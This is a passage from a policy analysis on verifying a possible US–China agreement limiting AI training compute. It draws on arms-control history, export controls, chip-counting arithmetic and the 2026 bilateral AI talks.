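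R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification, which fits the biological treaty much better than the naval one. The biological treaty had no inspections, so its failure shows the danger of omitting them but provides little evidence of how well they would work. Japan announced its departure from the naval treaty two years before its obligations ended, and a major reason was resentment of its lower ratio. Better inspections would not have kept Japan in the treaty, but they might have exposed smaller violations, such as the several Japanese cruisers that exceeded the weight limit.

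R Street also argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage," because nobody can judge a model's abilities by counting its parameters. This is a good objection to a limit on models, but a chip count is quite similar to tonnage. The warning about withdrawal is more serious, because a country that kept its fabs running could expand quickly after leaving an AI agreement, much as Japan could with its shipyards.

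SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles, was also unequal. It allowed the Soviet Union roughly 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted the lower limit because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. The Soviets refused inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on satellites to check compliance. The US Congress then asked for equal limits in any future treaty.

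The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and put each side's inspectors outside the other's factory. Americans watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviets watched one at Magna, Utah. The Americans had much more to check, because Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one, while the United States had no similar overlap. The two governments still agreed to equal access. China and the United States could do the same for SMIC and TSMC's Arizona plant, even if inspectors expected to find different things at each.

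Factory-gate inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring, mainly by national intelligence, had been adequate. The treaty failed because Washington could not make Russia comply after detecting the missile. A later treaty, New START, dropped continuous factory monitoring because it was expensive and reportedly not very useful. Such monitoring would probably be more useful for chips, because they don't need flight tests that satellites and radar can detect, as missiles do.

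### How much verification is enough

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have visited the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept. Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either one.

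The difference could still have mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 6 percent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with three inspections, and a 14 percent chance with seven. If the Soviets carried out five secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one site would rise to 28 percent with three inspections and 55 percent with seven. Whether either number of inspections was enough would depend on how much Moscow stood to gain from testing and lose from exposure, which seismologists could not determine.

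In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors on each other's territory. A US–China agreement could similarly cover only data centers large enough for satellites to find, but that would leave out the hidden clusters that cause the most concern.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why the argument lasted so long. A country could muffle an underground test by setting it off inside a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and demanded safeguards against it, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and how badly a country would suffer if it were caught. Both sides had some technical grounds for their views.

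Governments have also accepted far less verification when they saw little reason for the other side to cheat. A 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance once inspections under an earlier treaty ended. They still expected Russia to comply because its arsenal cost so much to maintain. Few analysts would expect China to reduce its stock of AI chips to save money.

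Better technology has not settled the dispute over testing either. The organization preparing to enforce a complete test ban runs a network designed to have 300 sensor stations. The network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but the ban is still not in force. At the 2026 NPT conference, the United States accused China of conducting a prohibited test in 2020 and tried to remove language supporting the ban.

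### Where chips differ from uranium and warships

AI chips have many more legal uses than the weapons in these cases. Any banned missile an inspector found was a violation, and laboratory tests can distinguish weapons-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel. Undeclared chips would be illegal whatever they were used for, but they would be a small fraction of the millions of chips in ordinary commercial use, whereas a missing missile was one of hundreds or a few thousand.

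Chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas plutonium from 1955 could still go into a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to keep monitoring a fab, because the newest chips would matter most. Reconstructing its history once, as inspectors did for South Africa's nuclear program, would not be enough. They would also have less time to react. The IAEA visits plants every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon, but a large hidden cluster could break a strict limit on training within a day. The naval powers had far longer, since their treaty generally allowed them to replace a battleship only after 20 years.

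Commercial secrecy would be a bigger obstacle in chip factories than it was at Votkinsk, a state arms plant that had no customers to lose. Nuclear inspections are a better comparison. Japan demanded strict confidentiality rules to protect its nuclear industry, and governments have let inspectors work near sensitive centrifuge designs. In a 1998 history, the IAEA reported no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970. That record is encouraging, but the inspectors worked for an international agency rather than a rival government.

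## How export policy and treaty terms could change the imbalance

American export rules already affect how hard it would be to verify China's computing power, because they influence how many AI chips Chinese companies buy abroad and how many they make. A treaty could make verification easier by requiring less certainty about hidden chips.

Export policy affects both what Washington could offer or withhold in negotiations and how much of China's chip supply outsiders can count. A complete ban on chip sales would give Washington something valuable to lift, but every AI chip that China then acquired would be smuggled or made in China. A policy that strengthens Washington's bargaining position can therefore make an agreement harder to verify.

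### Whether controls slow Chinese production or drive it

CFR, which supports export controls, credits them with holding SMIC at 7-nanometer technology. It calculated in December 2025 that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. A small industry is easier to verify because the same percentage error leaves fewer chips uncounted. If inspectors undercounted Huawei's 2026 output by 5 percent, they would miss about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

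But controls also give buyers a reason to disguise what they buy. According to CFR, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, which left analysts unsure how many of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chips had come from SMIC. Outsiders could not count Chinese output well in 2025, even though it was small.

Opponents of the export controls argue that the controls created the Chinese chip industry that now worries Washington. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) begins its account in 2019, when the United States cut Huawei off from American technology. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. American policy on AI chips then became unpredictable. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the rules, but the Commerce Department barred it in April 2025 and agreed to license it again in July. Chinese authorities then told companies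 not to buy it, citing security concerns.

In December 2025 the Trump administration offered Chinese companies the much more powerful H200, partly to keep them dependent on Nvidia. The administration approved sales to ten companies, but by mid-May 2026 Beijing had not let them buy any. Brookings infers that Beijing expected Washington to withdraw the H200 as soon as Chinese companies had learned to use it. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, concludes that controls now only help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency.

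This history is good evidence that restrictions gave Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, but weaker evidence that sales would have prevented this. China set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, well before Washington restricted Huawei. Brookings also compares chips with payment cards. Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of its market for years while China UnionPay developed, although both companies were eager to enter. If Beijing has treated chips the same way, looser American export controls might have slowed domestic production but probably would not have stopped it.

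CFR thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. That explanation became less convincing when Beijing then turned down the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing could still be holding out for something it wants more, such as chipmaking machines.

### What chip sales would reveal

If Beijing allowed H200 purchases, they would be well documented. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It limits shipments of a chip to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. American laboratories check each shipment, but they may test only a sample of the chips. Exporters must also list any remote users from China and seven other places.

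CFR considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so these would provide more than three times as much as Huawei's expected output. Foreign sales records would then cover about 77 percent of the computing power China acquired that year from H200s and Huawei chips. But inspectors would know no more about Huawei's chips than before, and a 5 percent undercount of them would still hide 44,000 H100-equivalents. If the treaty set a fixed limit, the size of this hidden amount would matter more than its share of the total.

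US chip sales to China would reduce the number of uncounted chips only if Huawei made fewer. That is unlikely in the short run, because memory supply, not demand, limits Huawei's output. Over several years, sales might discourage investment in Chinese chips. Brookings quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who warns that large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of domestic alternatives. That would explain why Beijing forbids such purchases.

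Better tracking could also discourage buyers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations. This would help inspectors find smuggled chips. But Beijing objected to the H20 on security grounds, and it would probably object more strongly to a chip that reported its location to an American company.

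### The new rule on overseas data centers

The latest American restrictions cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centers that share work as a single system count as one.

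Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would reach the strictest proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under six weeks. The US government has therefore given itself a way to learn about Chinese computing abroad at roughly the scale that treaty would require. The Chinese government has no comparable source of information about American companies.

The rule will improve visibility only if Washington grants licenses and Chinese companies keep renting. ChinaTalk estimated that they rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. If they lose that access, they will have to look for replacements at home, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about that many H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2028. Chips that only Chinese companies have recorded would then replace chips in Malaysia that an American company sold and a foreign company rents out. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests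 that this offshore computing is more than marginal, but Brookings disagrees. If Brookings is right, the rule would have little effect either way.

Another part of the rule should improve visibility without this drawback. When an unapproved designer orders an advanced chip, fabs and packaging companies must presume it is an AI chip for data centers. The rule narrows the ways they can overcome that presumption, so another company would find it harder to secretly order dies for Huawei.

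Restrictions on chipmaking machines take longer to have their full effect. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which MacCarthy describes as an effort to make allies restrict more chipmaking equipment. If it worked, SMIC would expand more slowly, but foreign toolmakers would lose the sales and servicing records that show which machines SMIC has, and Chinese toolmakers would gain customers. Washington would get a smaller Chinese industry now but less visibility into it in the 2030s. That tradeoff is reasonable only if Washington expects to need an agreement soon or not at all.

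### Terms that do not require equal certainty

Treaty terms differ greatly in how much they require inspectors to know about domestic fabs.

| Term | What inspectors need to know about domestic fabs | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|
| A high limit on training runs | A rough total for each year | The United States, which has fewer Chinese chips to count |
| Reciprocal visits to a few declared sites | The output of the fabs they visit | It depends on the sites |
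| Advance notice of large training runs | Nothing | The country that is behind |
| An incident channel | Nothing | The country that receives more warnings |
| Monitored chip sales in return for fab access | A close count, which the access would provide | China gains computing power, the United States gains information |
| Short, renewable terms | Output since the last renewal | The country whose position is improving |

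### How the permitted training run sets the number of chips

A higher limit on training runs makes small hidden stocks harmless. The number of chips a government would need to reach the limit is

chips = permitted operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × duration)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. The table assumes H100s with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization. The last column compares the number for a one-year run with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

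| Permitted operations | H100s for a 90-day run | H100s for a one-year run | One-year number as a share of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 79 | 0.01% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 790 | 0.1% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 7,900 | 0.9% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 79,000 | 9% |

A government in a hurry would need about four times as many chips as one willing to wait a year, so cautious inspectors would plan for the patient one. If the limit were 10^24, they would have to keep the number of untracked chips below 79, which no method of monitoring fabs could guarantee. If it were 10^27, they could miss almost a tenth of Huawei's annual output, and an estimate from outside the fab and a few visits might be enough. A hidden cluster of Huawei chips running at 20 percent utilization would need twice the computing power shown.

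The higher limit would help Washington more than Beijing, because 79,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5 percent of the American output that the Institute for Progress forecast for 2026.

Even a limit of 10^27 operations is not "well above" what China could hide, because uncertainty about smuggled chips alone exceeds a million H100-equivalents. A million H100s could perform more than 10^28 operations in a year. A limit above that would be over ten times the most permissive proposal, and might allow most of the training runs that an agreement was meant to prevent. Governments would have to use declarations and searches to reduce the uncertainty about existing chip stocks before a high limit could make up for poor knowledge of the fabs.

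The margin would also shrink as Chinese production grew, and better training methods would have a similar effect. Chatham House argues that developers increasingly improve their models with more efficient algorithms instead of more computing power. If a new method halved the operations needed to train a dangerous model, the treaty's limit would have to fall by half, and half as many hidden chips would be enough to exceed it.

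### Visits, notices and renewals

Reciprocal visits to a few declared sites could improve outside estimates of how many chips a country has, though they would not establish the total. If inspectors measured the yield at one SMIC fab, they could apply it to wafers from similar SMIC plants, but they would have to allow for the chance that Beijing had shown them its least productive line. An agreement could let each government choose from a list of the other's sites, so that Washington could visit fabs and Beijing could visit the data centers where American companies train their most advanced models.

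The two countries could give each other advance notice of large training runs without knowing anything about each other's fabs. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and each could check the other's notices because its satellites detected launches. Training runs are not visible in this way. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 H100s, and satellites can identify most undisguised data centers of that size, but they cannot show what the chips are doing. Notices would therefore prevent misunderstandings about declared runs, which would mostly benefit the country that was behind, but they would do nothing about secret runs.

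A short term would limit how many chips a government could hide before the other side could renegotiate. If inspectors missed 5 percent of Huawei's output each year and output stayed at its 2026 level, China would have 44,000 uncounted H100-equivalents after one year and 88,000 after two. Those 88,000 would be enough to break a limit of 10^27 within another year. Annual renewal would let Washington ask for better access before the uncounted stock became that large. It would also let Beijing demand more each year as its fabs grew. As each deadline approached, both governments would have reason to prepare for a race in case the other didn't renew.

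The two countries already manage some of their economic disputes through agreements that expire. A truce on tariffs and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were both due to end on November 10, 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). An AI agreement would differ because chips hidden while it was in force would still exist after it ended, whereas either government can raise a tariff again in a day.

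### Trading chips for access to fabs

Trading monitored chip sales for fab access would address the imbalance most directly. The United States would let China buy AI chips, with records of where they went, and China would let inspectors count the output of SMIC and of its memory and packaging plants. This would give Washington the information it most lacks and Beijing computing power it cannot yet make.

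The timing of deliveries would matter because Washington could not recall the chips if Beijing expelled the inspectors. At three million H200s a year, ending inspections after six months would leave Beijing with 1.5 million, or about 1.7 times Huawei's expected output for the whole of 2026. Washington could reduce this risk by selling far fewer at first and requiring a full inspection of past production records before the first delivery. But Beijing might not think a small quantity was worth opening SMIC to inspectors, especially since it refused H200s when they came with no inspections.

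Chipmaking machines would tempt Beijing more. Stanciuc reports that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. But a lithography machine can be used to make chips for many years after inspectors leave, and each new machine adds to the production that inspectors have to count.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) might be a better thing to trade. Huawei needs it now, and chip production uses it up, so ending deliveries would hurt China within months. Foreign sellers would also have a record of every stack. But Beijing would have to accept a new dependence on foreign suppliers. The offer would also lose value as Chinese memory production grew, and might be worth little by 2028.

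Any of these trades would depend on promises that Beijing has reason to doubt. The Commerce Department reversed its policy on the H20 within about three months. The AI Overwatch Act, also before Congress, would give legislators power over advanced chip exports, so a president might be unable to deliver chips already promised. Chatham House considers export controls a poor bargaining tool, partly because American policy has been inconsistent. Smuggling also weakens the offer. ChinaTalk estimated that China had obtained about as much computing power from smugglers as from legal imports.

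A treaty with fixed delivery dates could make American promises more credible. It might also need to let China reduce fab access in proportion to any missed deliveries. That would protect China if US policy changed, but verification would then fail whenever the two countries had a trade dispute.

### The 2026 talks

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up an incident channel. At talks in New York on September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency," but presented the idea as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

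The governments announced the results later that week, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which contain nearly identical commitments to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese statement calls it AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same commitments, none of which mentions verification or chip production.

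The incident channel remains vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would require a warning or what a warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Discovering an undeclared data center could count as an incident, but only if the governments defined "incident" broadly and had first agreed on what each must declare.

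Some American officials want to keep the dialogue with China narrow. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as writing that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." An agreement with inspectors and an international register of chips would be hard to reconcile with that position, but one in which the two governments count each other's chips directly might be easier to defend in Washington.

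Bessent outlined the dialogue's agenda on November 10. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. Both subjects concern declared models, so the two sides could discuss them without knowing anything about each other's fabs.

The new rule on overseas data centers came out just before Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Beijing condemned it on November 17 and threatened countermeasures (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The meeting was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews,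 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The main reported result on AI was an understanding between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, which Bessent described to CNBC (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work. Counting chips would not help to verify the understanding, since a weapon can run the same software on the same chips with or without a human approving its decisions.

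The existing talks offer no obvious place to negotiate an exchange of chips for fab access. Greer kept export controls out of the September talks, and the two governments' new Board of Trade covers only goods that neither considers strategic.
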